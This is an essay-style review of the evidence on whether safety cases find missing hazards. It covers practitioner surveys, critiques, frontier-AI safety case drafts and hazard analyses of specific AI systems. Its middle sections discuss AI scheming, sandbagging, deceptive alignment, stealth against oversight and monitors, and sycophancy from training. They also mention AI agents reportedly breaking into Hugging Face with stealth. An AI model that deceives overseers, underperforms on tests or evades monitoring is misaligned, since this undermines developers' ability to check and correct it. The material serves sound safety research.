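For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues invited 39 practitioners and six academics, whom they knew personally or had met through software safety conferences, to be interviewed. Nine agreed: two software developers, two safety analysts, a research engineer, two assessors from an American federal certifying agency and two university researchers. They had between 6 and 25 years of experience in fields such as cars, railways, medical devices and aircraft. Each spoke for 45 to 60 minutes about why they used safety cases and what made them difficult, and was then asked to rate the importance of each benefit from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important).

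| Benefit | People who mentioned it | Average importance |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating the safety argument | 7 | 3.86 |
| Thinking about safety more rigorously | 3 | 3.86 |
| Arguing for new systems that no regulation covers yet | 2 | 3.71 |
| Diagrams that are easy to understand | 4 | 3.14 |

Whole-number ratings from nine people could not produce these averages, but ratings from seven could, so apparently two people did not answer the survey. The difference between 3.86 and 3.71 would then be one point in one person's rating.

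More rigorous thinking is the benefit closest to finding hazards. One safety analyst described writing down an argument and suddenly wondering, "That's the assumption. But do we have evidence that it is true?" On the hospital ward, someone might ask the same about the assumption that the log contains all credible hazards, which could lead the team to the stopped blood thinner. But the analyst described only noticing an unsupported assumption, and did not mention finding a hazard as a result.

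The only others who mentioned this benefit were the two software developers. The assessors, who receive the finished argument, talked instead about clear communication and readable diagrams. This difference fits the experiments with trees, in which people did better at building a diagram than at noticing what was missing from someone else's. With only nine participants, though, the difference may be due to chance.

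An interviewee may have mentioned finding hazards, even though it is not among the four benefits. Cheng and colleagues kept only the themes on which a coder who had not helped devise them substantially agreed with the team's reading of the interviews, so they would have dropped a remark about discovering a hazard if the coders disagreed on how to classify it.

Some participants worried that safety cases are so flexible that a manufacturer might overlook or omit some aspect of safety. They evidently did not expect writing a safety case to expose every omission. Seven of the nine participants recommended involving more people, including outside reviewers, to strengthen the safety analysis. One developer particularly wanted to include people who were not software developers.

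### Seventeen companies and their standards

*The many faces of safety cases* (Stålhane and Myklebust, 2023) reports group video interviews with 35 risk experts from 17 companies and organisations, most of them in Norway and Sweden. More than 15 had written safety cases, more than 15 had assessed them, and many had done both. The interviews were part of a Norwegian project on driverless buses, but none of the companies developed AI systems.

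All ten companies that explained why they wrote safety cases said they needed to show that they had followed the relevant standards and regulations. Thirteen mentioned better communication within the company or with outsiders such as customers and assessors. One company claimed that a safety case proves nothing and only describes how its engineers worked. Stålhane and Myklebust write that companies often use a safety case to absolve themselves of blame, and they compare its author to the supplier's lawyer. An author in that role has little reason to look for new hazards.

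Thirteen companies wanted to start the safety case as early as possible, but only three developed it continuously alongside the product. Eight kept track of which parts of the product each part of the safety case covered. At the others, an engineer who changes a component may not know which claims to reconsider, and so may miss the change's side effects. The FDA hoped safety cases would help pump manufacturers notice such effects.

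Eleven companies said that the safety case should come before the safety plan, which sets out how the project will meet its safety requirements. Even then, they would base the safety case partly on an early safety analysis and the hazard log, so it would start from a list of known hazards. Stålhane and Myklebust add that companies analyse safety in different ways, identify different dangerous events and therefore write different safety cases. If so, the hazards in the argument depend partly on the method of analysis chosen before anyone draws a diagram.

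Stålhane and Myklebust acknowledge that they interviewed nobody who did practical work on a safety-critical system, such as a programmer or a mechanical engineer. These workers could have said whether a hazard that surprised the safety case author was already known. At BlackBerry QNX, for example, programmers already knew that colleagues sometimes skipped the repeat check.

The interviewees also described safety cases that had become a "garbage can" for every concern anybody had, relevant or not. Such safety cases are hard to review, but an engineer can act on a concern that somebody wrote down, unlike the ideas that hospital staff left out of their safety cases.

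Stålhane and Myklebust suggest adding a "negative safety case" that begins with "The system is unsafe if…". They expect it to help with maintenance and with moving a system to a new environment, but they do not report that any of the companies had tried one.

### What an engineer can remember

An engineer can remember that a hazard came up during work on a safety case, but usually can't know whether it would have come up anyway. Suppose a member of the ward's team says that they found the stopped blood thinner while writing the argument. Even if the memory is accurate, a pharmacist may have been due to compare 20 summaries with the notes the following week, in which case writing the argument only helped the team find the problem a few days sooner. People also can't report hazards they haven't noticed, so a team that missed several may honestly describe its safety case as thorough.

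General approval of safety cases is less informative than a memory of a particular hazard. Habli and colleagues observe that many practitioners are positive about safety cases, but add that, at worst, producing one might only convince engineers that it was valuable. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* quotes Buhl and colleagues, who write that, for AI, there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. People who agree to be interviewed about safety cases may also be keener on them than those who decline, and Cheng and colleagues heard from only nine of the 45 people they invited.

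Hobbs's account of QNX is also a self-report, but he could compare the result with the company's six earlier assurance cases for the same operating system. Each had both a GSN argument and a Bayesian network (a diagram for calculating probabilities), yet missed the problems that engineers later found by arguing that the system was unsafe. He reports that this approach exposed faults in design and implementation as well as procedure, and that the engineers could dismiss most of the doubts they raised. The comparison is imperfect because a seventh attempt might have found some of these problems with any method.

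Interviewers could get more useful answers by asking about one event at a time. They might ask an engineer to name the last hazard added to the log after the hazard analysis ended, then ask what people were doing when it came up, who already knew about it and what changed. They could check the answer against the log's dates and other team members' memories.

### Confidence without new hazards

Three of the 17 companies had begun to assign a probability to each claim and argument to calculate overall confidence. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve ways of doing this. Most of the people who proposed these methods offered only an example in which the answer looked plausible. Graydon and Holloway found that nine of the twelve could give implausible answers.

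Even a reliable formula for confidence could use only the claims and numbers it was given, as with the sums of doubt in Assurance 2.0. In practice, engineers more often judge confidence through peer review, defeaters and checklists. These methods have their own weaknesses, but a reviewer can raise something the argument omits.

### Seven claims about assurance cases

Rinehart, Rowanhill and Knight (2017), in *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, spent a year investigating assurance cases for NASA. They surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. Habli and colleagues list the seven claims they extracted, which in slightly simplified form are that assurance cases:

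1. succeed where they are suitable;
2. are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone;
3. improve on earlier ways of allocating responsibility;
4. organise information more effectively;
5. address the challenges of modern certification;
6. make certification more efficient;
7. provide a practical and robust way to establish due diligence.

Only the claim about comprehensiveness bears directly on missing hazards, and it is ambiguous. An assurance case might be more comprehensive because it covers hazards that the other methods missed, or because it combines their results in one document. The comparison with other methods "alone" also favors assurance cases, because a team that writes one after its usual hazard analysis has done more work than a team that stops after the analysis. A second analysis might have revealed as much in the same time.

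The claim that assurance cases succeed where they are suitable is almost impossible to refute, because a supporter can always say that a failed project was unsuitable. Habli and colleagues find all seven claims too broad to study easily. They also note that Rinehart and colleagues relied entirely on interviews and on literature that contained very little systematic empirical work.

### What Habli, Alexander and Hawkins want to know

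Habli and colleagues judge the evidence for the value of safety cases to be poor. They dismiss reports of successful large projects, such as the Channel Tunnel, as little more than detailed anecdotes. All three authors have worked on safety case methods for years, so they had no obvious reason to understate the evidence. They still say there are many good reasons to think safety cases are a sensible idea, and acknowledge that it is hard to measure whether any safety activity works.

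In *Towards Efficacy Hypotheses for Safety Cases*, Graydon (2020) tried to turn the broad claims into testable ones. Habli and colleagues quote a template for them, in which a *form of argument* produces more or better *value of some kind* for some *actor* than an *alternative* does. For the ward, one hypothesis might be that a GSN argument reveals more unlisted hazards to the project team than a checklist does. The template is useful here because researchers using it must name both the alternative and who benefits.

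Habli and colleagues object that the template leaves out the type of system and the circumstances in which people build it. They also think Graydon's many small hypotheses do not obviously fit together. They call each one a variance theory because it relates one quantity to another, such as the use of GSN to the number of hazards found. They want researchers to develop process theories as well, which explain how a safety case changes what people do.

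In one possible process theory for the ward, the author has to support the claim that the hazard log is complete, so she asks the pharmacists what else goes wrong. One of them mentions stopped drugs, the team adds the hazard to the log, and the programmers connect the summariser to the prescription chart. In a rival theory, the author cites the minutes of last spring's HAZOP, the reviewer accepts them, and the tidy diagram makes everyone less likely to ask the pharmacists. An observer could tell within a few weeks which was happening, without waiting for a patient to come to harm.

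Habli and colleagues recommend comparing rival theories like these, including some that are unfavourable to safety cases. They see little point in testing whether a safety case has no effect at all, since it at least takes money from other safety work. A study might also show when a theory applies. For example, people writing a safety case might look harder for problems only when they expect a regulator to review their work closely.

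Habli and colleagues suggest that the effort of writing a safety case may be part of how it works. In a talk on whether AI would write assurance cases any better, Bloomfield (2025) distinguished people who produce good cases because they struggle from people who produce good ones despite struggling. If a language model had written the argument for the ward, the document might have been better, but nobody would have needed to consult the pharmacists.

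### A safety case, a hazard log and certification records

As an example of the research they want, Habli and colleagues outline a study of aircraft software. It would compare three ways of justifying confidence in the software's safety:

- a structured safety case in GSN;
- a detailed hazard log showing that every risk is low or tolerable;
- the records that DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, requires, including a summary in ordinary prose.

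Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to find out whether engineers had come to understand and control the ways software failures contribute to hazards. They would then count safety events caused by the software over five years of operation.

Habli and colleagues expect the answer to depend on how new the system is. They suggest that a clearer and more rigorous argument might reduce the number of safety events for software that steers an unmanned aircraft along a taxiway, but might make very little difference for the wheel brakes of an ordinary piloted airliner. They add that too much rigour could backfire if mathematical notation made the argument harder to discuss, a concern Graydon had also raised about formal arguments.

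The study would be difficult to carry out. Habli and colleagues admit that managers are unlikely to pay for the same safety work several times, and if each method were used on a different system, any difference in results might be due to the systems. Five years may also be too short. Suppose that software with only a hazard log averages four safety events in that time, and that a safety case would halve this to two. If the events occur independently, the software with the safety case would still have at least as many events as the other about 27% of the time.

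The proposed measures also don't cover hazards missing from the engineers' log. Engineers could learn much more about how software contributes to the hazards already listed without adding any new ones.

Habli and colleagues consider case studies more practical, especially those in which researchers observe a team at work. An observer on the ward could note who first mentioned the stopped blood thinner, whether the team was drawing the diagram or talking to a pharmacist at the time, and whether anyone changed the software afterwards.

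## Early safety case drafts for advanced AI models

Since 2024, researchers and AI companies have published draft safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Unlike with the confidential pump submissions, readers can see where the hazards in these drafts came from. The authors mostly took them from company policies, earlier research or expert advice before they began the argument. The clearest example of a missing hazard comes from outside reviewers of a Google DeepMind draft.

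### Proposals from 2024

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, sorted the arguments that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe into four types:

- **Inability:** the system could not cause the catastrophe even if it tried.
- **Control:** strong enough safeguards would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could do it but will behave well.
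- **Deference:** credible AI advisers vouch for a system much more powerful than today's.

A claim that the ward summariser cannot order drugs is an inability argument, and a claim that the blocking software will catch an invented dose is a control argument. Both arguments address a harm that someone has already thought of.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches, as an illustration, the contents of a safety case for a model that anyone with a free account could use. It follows AI companies' existing safety frameworks in considering only catastrophic risks from certain capabilities. In the sketch, the risk is unacceptable if the model has a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The developer argues that the model stays below several "red lines", which are levels of dangerous capability set by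 experts. The list of risks comes from a separate risk identification report, so if that report missed a risk, the developer would draw no red line for it and would not test for it.

One of Buhl and colleagues' requirements could, however, lead a developer to find a missing hazard. The developer must show that it followed its own framework and also justify that framework, including the assumption that a model below every threshold is safe enough. Someone defending that assumption might try to imagine a dangerous model that crosses no threshold. Buhl and colleagues also write that explicit arguments can expose flaws in reasoning and gaps in assurance. But one of the two works they cite for this is the review by Sujan and colleagues, who found that industries had adopted safety cases because the idea seemed sensible.

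Two more documents from 2024 also started from known dangers. Balesni and colleagues wrote about scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They assumed the AI was misaligned, so they did not have to argue about its motives, but they still needed to know what harm it could do. Anthropic published three sketches of safety case components for "ASL-4", one of the levels in its policy that determine how strict its precautions should be.

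### From a cyber risk to a test score

The most detailed of the early drafts concerns computer attacks. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how a developer could argue that a model is not capable enough to create an unacceptable cyber risk. They set no numerical limit on that risk because they think nobody can yet evaluate one reliably. In simplified form, the argument runs as follows:

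1. The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if it poses none through conventional attacks and none through novel ones.
2. For conventional attacks, the developer chooses "risk models", each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the AI helps a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
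3. Nobody can test this directly, so the developer chooses proxy tasks. These are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player has to find a string of text hidden in a computer system.
4. Experiments or expert estimates establish how well non-experts and apprentices do without the AI.
5. The developer tests the AI on the exercises, alone or with people using it. If the results stay below the apprentice's level, the developer concludes that the AI cannot give a non-expert that much help.

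The template includes a claim of completeness at almost every step. The table lists the main claims and what would go unnoticed if each were false.

| Step | Claim of completeness | Support for it | What could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| From all risks to cyber risk | Every major kind of risk is on the list | Outside assessments or a hazard analysis | A kind of risk nobody listed |
| From cyber risk to types of attack | Every attack is conventional or novel | Logic | Nothing, but "novel" names no attack |
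| From conventional attacks to risk models | The choice of risk models is adequate | Earlier research or outside checks | An attacker, method or target nobody chose |
| From risk model to proxy tasks | The developer has checked everything that makes a task a good proxy | None | A skill the exercises do not require |
| From proxy tasks to test results | The developer knows every reason the AI might score too low | None | An ability the tests did not bring out |

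Goemans and colleagues took their risk models mainly from research by Nevo and colleagues and advice from the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body where several of them worked.

The categories of conventional and novel attacks cover every possible attack, but "novel" only means "not conventional", which does not help anyone identify a particular attack. Goemans and colleagues accept that a developer may be unable to foresee novel attacks. They want the developer to monitor the released model, revise the safety case when something new appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. They concede that harm could outpace this response and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. Once people have downloaded copies of an open model, the developer cannot withdraw it. Under this plan, the developer finds new hazards through monitoring after release, and the safety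 case only documents how that monitoring will be done.

The template also relies on testing the easiest attacks first. Goemans and colleagues reason that if the AI cannot help with those, it is unlikely to be dangerous in harder ones. This works if attacks differ only in the skill they need, but an AI can also increase the number of attacks someone carries out. Suppose a fraudster fools one in every thousand people he writes to. With an AI to write the messages, he contacts a million people instead of ten thousand, and his victims rise from 10 to 1,000. His skill has not changed, so a test of whether the AI makes him more skilled would miss the added harm.

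Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They recommend research on attacks that AI makes larger or more frequent, and on AI systems that attack without a human, which they called speculative in 2024. None of the other 2024 drafts comes as close to reporting a missing hazard. Goemans and colleagues do not say whether they noticed the gap while building the template or already knew about it.

### Missing research is easier to see

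Goemans and colleagues also recommend research to develop better tests matched to each risk, collect more reliable data on how much AI helps people, deal with defeaters systematically, and attach probabilities to claims. They ask how a developer could ever know that it had identified all the relevant risk models, and call this kind of uncertainty perhaps the core challenge.

Drafting a safety case is a good way to find missing research. An author might write the claim that the AI did not deliberately do badly on its tests, a behaviour called sandbagging, and find that the available evidence is weak. The poorly supported claim shows what scientists need to work on, which helps a research institute decide what to fund. But the author had to know about sandbagging to write the claim, and a danger nobody knows about would not show up as a gap in the safety case.

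Researchers published several more drafts in 2025. Some at the UK institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, sketched an alignment safety case based on debate between AI systems, and others there contributed to an example of one for safeguards against misuse. Misalignment and misuse were already known hazards, so the researchers were working out how to address them.

Lee and colleagues' design for safety case software follows the same order of work. One program would import the results of a risk assessment, use them to select the claims the case needs, and later add results from tests and monitoring. A second program would help regulators check the case for completeness. It could confirm that every imported risk has a claim, but regulators would miss any risk absent from the assessment unless they had their own list. Lee and colleagues also observe that AI developers discover failure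 modes through stress testing and deliberate attempts to make models misbehave. The tests then find the hazards, and someone has to update the safety case afterward.

### Harm without stealth

In May 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the use of the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. It has three main parts:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned AI would need both the stealth of a top human and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and how people are using and overseeing it.
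2. Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both.
3. Therefore Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and DeepMind designed a set of tests to support line 2. Line 1 is a claim of completeness, because it means that every route to severe harm requires stealth and situational awareness. Phuong and colleagues described three threats: sabotage of code, research and decisions.

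Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, call the three threats a useful starting point, but they found no hazard log, no recognised method of hazard analysis and no argument that the list was complete. Six people worked on the review for about a day a week over three months. They used Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield helped to develop, and had only limited contact with DeepMind.

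The reviewers looked for past cases of severe harm that involved no stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, the faults got past ordinary checks and into systems where one mistake could do enormous damage.

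DeepMind's safety case did not define severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold, which for financial harm was a loss of more than $1 billion. CrowdStrike's update caused losses above this threshold, but Knight Capital's loss was less than half the threshold. One good counterexample is still enough to refute a universal claim, and the reviewers conclude that an unreliable AI could cause severe harm even if it is not misaligned.

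Whether DeepMind overlooked a hazard depends on what it meant the safety case to cover. In its diagram, DeepMind claims that the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned", but the surrounding text mostly discusses harm from scheming. The reviewers were unsure whether harm from mistakes was in scope. If it was, the safety case left out a large class of accidents. Even if it was not, the CrowdStrike example matters, because DeepMind supported line 1 by claiming that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm.

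The published argument did not cover the danger of mistakes, but DeepMind already knew about it. A month earlier, Shah and colleagues at the company had named mistakes as one of several categories of AI risk, and five of them also co-wrote the safety case. The review reports no change to the model or to how DeepMind used it, though DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft.

It is also unclear how many of the reviewers' findings came from their method. They credit Assurance 2.0 with bringing important concerns to light. But before the structured work began, each of them had read the safety case alone and noted doubts, and together these notes already contained many of the later findings. The reviewers with more experience of AI and safety engineering noticed more. One reviewer noted early on that an AI would not need stealth if nobody was monitoring it effectively, which is an objection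 to line 1. These first readings came before any annotated diagrams or counter-cases, but they were not quite unaided, because the team had studied Assurance 2.0 and CAE the week before.

DeepMind probably made the reviewers' task easier by stating line 1 outright. If it had published only its test scores, the reviewers would first have had to work out what the scores were supposed to prove. An explicit claim that something is always necessary prompts readers to look for exceptions, and here the reviewers looked beyond the document to real accidents. The claim would have prompted the same search whether it was written as a plain sentence or drawn in a diagram.

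Most of the other problems the reviewers found were gaps in evidence or definition. Of the nine examples in their summary, only one concerns the identification of hazards. They judged that the stealth tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack stealth in real use. They also drew a model of an AI system used in a company, with eleven components including its memory, tools and human reviewers. DeepMind had tested only one of these components, the language model.

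The reviewers recommend that outsiders analyse the risks independently and then compare their results with the developer's. The reviewers brainstormed the risks themselves, so their findings came partly from this separate hazard analysis.

### The same argument in a robot company

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to reuse DeepMind's argument for a different purpose. They invented a company called RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people in factories and laboratories. Its chief executive wants an AI coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write some of the robots' software. Over 12 weeks, four team members, helped by two others, played the experts who write the safety case and the manager who has to decide.

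The argument did not transfer well. DeepMind had assumed its own oversight, which a customer does not acquire with the model. The threshold for severe harm was also far too high. The reviewers had put it at $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit of $10 million, and RobotCorp would not accept even one death. The team therefore put the scheming argument inside a wider case:

```
Unacceptable harm from the coding agent within
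three months: less than 1 in 10,000
├─ With human malice: less than 1 in 20,000
└─ Without human malice: less than 1 in 20,000
   ├─ From the agent's mistakes: less than 1 in 40,000
   └─ From scheming: less than 1 in 40,000
```

The two lowest limits add up to 1 in 20,000, and the two above them add up to 1 in 10,000. The team acknowledges that nobody derived the overall limit from anything. But dividing a total requires the writer to state what each share is for, and the argument now includes a separate branch for mistakes.

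Barrett and colleagues comment that safety engineers normally list the hazards first and then make an argument about each one. The scheming argument started with stealth and awareness, without showing that every route to harm depended on them. The team fixed this by dividing the wider case according to how harm could arise. This seems to support the idea that drawing a larger argument exposes what a smaller one omits, but the chief executive's instructions had already told the team to consider "scheming or mistakes", and it also had the earlier review, which warned about unreliable AI. The team then left mistakes and human malice to separate safety cases that it did not write.

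The team found more risks missing from its case when it compared the case with guidance on human insiders from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, which advises organisations on threats such as dishonest employees. For example, the team had not considered that an AI might be a bad influence on employees, and it had written little about the loss of commercial secrets. It also had not considered an AI that helps a malicious person access company data, partly because it had set misuse aside. Barrett and colleagues say this might count as a failure to choose the right risks in a real project.

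The team noticed these hazards after it had written its safety case, so they are better examples of missing hazards than the branch for mistakes. It found them by reading guidance from another field, which served much like a checklist. The safety case gave the team something to compare with the guidance, but a list of risks would have done that too. RobotCorp is fictional, so nobody could ask whether its engineers already knew about these hazards.

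The team also looked for simplifications in the argument and asked whether each was close enough to the truth to be useful. It tested four from DeepMind's case, including the assumption that an AI's stealth resembles a person's, and none passed. The team turned three into defeaters and had already replaced the fourth. This is a sensible way to question an argument, but the team already knew of several of these weaknesses from the review.

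A more unusual entry in its list of 18 defeaters challenges the team's subclaim that it had identified all residual risks. The objection is that employees might change their behaviour in unforeseeable ways as they get used to the agent. The team rated this as serious and judged that neither more evidence nor a better argument could remove it. A company can monitor how its staff behave, but only once they are using the agent.

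Barrett and colleagues call their method "generative" because working through it changed the plan. The manager's decision changed from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more safeguards and evidence. That would be a worthwhile result in a real company, but the plan changed mainly because the team could not answer the objections it already had.

They also expect inability arguments to stop working for the most capable models. They cite the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents showed in 2026 while breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

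### Criticism from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise these drafts from the standpoint of traditional safety engineering. They mainly object that the drafts justify releasing a model that already exists. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not simply because the planes did not crash in tests. An AI developer that starts its safety case early could still change the training data or choose a different design.

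Starting early would help with any hazard that takes time to fix, as Hawkins also argues, but it would not by itself tell the developer what to look for. Feakins and colleagues find the drafts inconsistent on that point. Clymer and colleagues defined a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether giving an AI the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the damage is that large, and who decides. Under Clymer's threshold, nothing in the ward's hazard log would count, although any of its entries could kill a patient. A high threshold may be reasonable for a company worried about catastrophes, but it excludes many hazards before the analysis begins.

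They also object that the cyber template bases its claim that an AI poses no risk of novel attacks directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. This is a minor problem of notation, since Adelard makes the argument box optional, but writing out the argument would have exposed a weakness in the claim. Evidence of good monitoring shows that a developer should notice a new kind of attack, but it doesn't show that there is no risk of one.

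Feakins and colleagues also object to Clymer and colleagues' suggestion of reviewing "risk cases" alongside safety cases, saying that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases and that Britain's Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases. But a separate argument that the system is dangerous would be a countercase, and could be useful whatever it is called.

Feakins and colleagues offer an alternative, a GSN argument about two hazardous events. One is deceptive alignment, in which an AI only appears to share its developers' aims. The other is an AI that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. It explains how to manage a hazard more completely than most of the earlier drafts do. But Feakins and colleagues chose both events before they drew the diagram, partly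 from the drafts they criticise, and they say that these are only two of many. They hope that building the argument will help developers notice gaps in their work, but they do not report that it revealed a third event.

A shorter example in the same paper comes closer to finding a missing hazard. To stop a model from giving out dangerous information about weapons, its developer might train it on people's ratings of its answers. Feakins and colleagues note that this training can also make the model more likely to flatter its users, and that someone then has to decide whether to accept that risk. Asking what a safeguard might make worse is a practical way to look for further hazards, although researchers already knew about this side effect.

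*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to one of the published safety case drafts and reports that the method can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss.

### Risk reports instead of safety cases

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in 2025 that AI companies should publish risk reports instead of safety cases. He doubts that companies will manage to write safety cases that deserve high confidence, because security and scheming are both so hard to deal with. He also thinks that safety cases harm people's judgement, and he wants developers to concentrate on collecting evidence.

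Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case does involve collecting evidence about risks, from the start of development. They think Greenblatt has criticised a bad version of the method, the "paper safety" that Haddon-Cave condemned. Mylius replies that a systematic hazard analysis would improve a company's risk assessment even if the company never wrote a convincing safety case.

Both replies are fair, but they don't answer much of Greenblatt's objection. If the benefit comes from collecting evidence and analysing hazards, a company could do both and then publish a risk report. In that report, it could also describe a danger without having to show that it is under control, much as the hospital teams could write that their own service was unsafe. A risk report would still omit any hazards the company had not found.

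Anthropic has published reports on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed two of these reports, in October 2025 and March 2026. The team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case describes METR's reviews as the closest work to its own, but says one difference is that its own contact with the developer was limited. Reviewers with closer contact could find out which hazards the developer's staff already knew about.

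## Hazard analyses of particular AI systems, and the incidents that tested them

Analysts have studied several real AI systems in much the same way as the imaginary ward summariser, by listing what could go wrong in a specific use. Two of these studies also led to changes in the system. Self-driving cars add another kind of evidence, because they have been on public roads long enough to have accidents that their makers may or may not have foreseen.

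### An image generator

*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applied two of the standard methods, FMEA and STPA, to the same AI product, which turns a written prompt into pictures. The researchers interviewed eight people who had developed or evaluated such models and held workshops with 15 artists who used them. One researcher then led the analyses, spending 10 to 12 hours on each, and three colleagues commented on her drafts.

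| Part of the product's life | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters | 14 | 16 |
| An artist's use of the product | 11 | 9 |

These counts depend heavily on how the analyst divides up the work. Preparing the data involved six filtering steps, and 18 of the 22 failure modes are the same three repeated for each step: the filter does nothing, removes too little or removes too much. An analyst who had divided the same work into 12 steps would probably have listed about twice as many failure modes.

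Many of the findings were already public, such as the danger that filters miss sexual images in the training data. A more surprising finding was that the filter for non-English text might also delete new English words, or words that only certain social groups use. The product could then fail to interpret the language of artists from those groups correctly. The researcher found this problem by considering each filter's possible unintended effects. STPA revealed the same problem and others between teams, such as responsible AI specialists sending their requirements too late for the product team to use.

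Rismani and colleagues call some of these findings novel because they had not seen them in the literature or the media, but they also note that companies usually keep internal problems confidential. Late requirements could therefore be new to the literature but very familiar to the product team. The researchers did not report asking the engineers which findings were new to them, and they did not report any change to a product.

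The study can't rank the two methods either, since the same person used both on the same interviews. Other researchers have adapted STPA further. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applied it to three AI systems, including one that doses insulin, and developed a guideline from that work. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) surveyed 31 papers because it was unclear how effective the adapted versions were. It then introduced another version, which also examines the individual layers of a model.

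### An adviser on sepsis

The AI Clinician recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive care patients with sepsis. It learned from past patients' records by reinforcement learning, in which software looks for the choices that earn the highest reward, in this case the patient's survival for 90 days. Festor, Jia and colleagues examined the system in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), using AMLAS, a method from York for building safety cases for machine learning.

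They defined four hazards from expert opinion and the medical literature:

- giving no vasopressors and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure;
- giving the maximum dose of vasopressors to a patient with high blood pressure;
- giving no fluid to a patient who has low blood pressure and probably too little fluid;
- giving the maximum dose of fluid to a patient who probably has too much already.

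The list comes from considering too much and too little of each drug, much as a HAZOP would. Doctors already knew of all four dangers, so the team did not discover a hazard. But the team defined each one precisely enough for a computer to recognise, which allowed it to add a penalty for hazardous decisions and retrain the model.

The records contained 984,269 points where someone had to choose a dose. Doctors made one of the four hazardous decisions at 21,489 of them. The original AI recommended such a decision at 20,079 and the retrained one at 18,929, about 6% fewer. Few studies of safety arguments show such a clear change in a system, although this system was a research prototype that was not used to treat patients.

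The improvement covers only the hazards for which the team had added a penalty. Festor and colleagues name others that developers of a finished product would have to consider, such as giving fluid rapidly to patients with heart failure. The team's choice of hazards also depended on what the hospital records contained.

Even a listed hazard can be hard to define. Doctors gave patients with very low blood pressure no vasopressors and little or no fluid more than half the time. The researchers suggest that doctors accepted the low pressure in some of these patients because they were otherwise fairly well. Doctors may also have had good reason to raise some patients' blood pressure well above normal, for example after certain brain haemorrhages. A penalty based on a rough definition of the hazard could teach the AI to avoid treatment that a few patients need.

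### An emergency brake and a road worker

SMIRK is software that brakes a car when it is about to hit a pedestrian. It runs only in a simulator. Its developers published the whole safety case, which is unusual. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a workshop where people from all the organisations involved identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something that isn't one, which the paper calls ghost braking.

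The team took most of its detailed requirements from an earlier pedestrian detector. The team limited SMIRK to upright pedestrians, so the safety case doesn't cover someone sitting or lying in the road. Reviewers then inspected the requirements separately, compared their findings, and added a requirement that SMIRK recognise pedestrians of any size or appearance. The engineers surely knew already that pedestrians vary in size, since some are children, but the documents hadn't mentioned it. The team also used the reviewers' separate findings to estimate how much work remained, with the kind of calculation described earlier for two teams on the ward.

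To prevent ghost braking, SMIRK has an anomaly detector that rejects anything too unlike the images it learned from. The team found that the detector could not reliably distinguish pedestrians from cylinders at close range, so they decided not to use it on objects less than 10 metres away. The finding changed the design, but it came from plotting test data.

The published results contain another weakness. The final tests used three simulated pedestrians that the software had not seen in training, with about 67,600 images of each:

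| Pedestrian | Images missed without the anomaly detector | Images missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Male road worker | 54 | 2,600 |

The anomaly detector reduced false detections but caused 2,762 more misses, 92% of which were of the road worker. His clothes are a likely reason, because everyone in the training images wore casual or business clothes.

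SMIRK still met its targets, which were averaged over all pedestrians. The safety case includes a log of the software's errors, as AMLAS requires. It discusses partly hidden pedestrians, distant children and the problem at close range, but does not mention the road worker. Anyone who checked which pedestrians the anomaly detector was rejecting could have found him in the team's tables. The structure of the argument instead directed attention to whether each number met its target.

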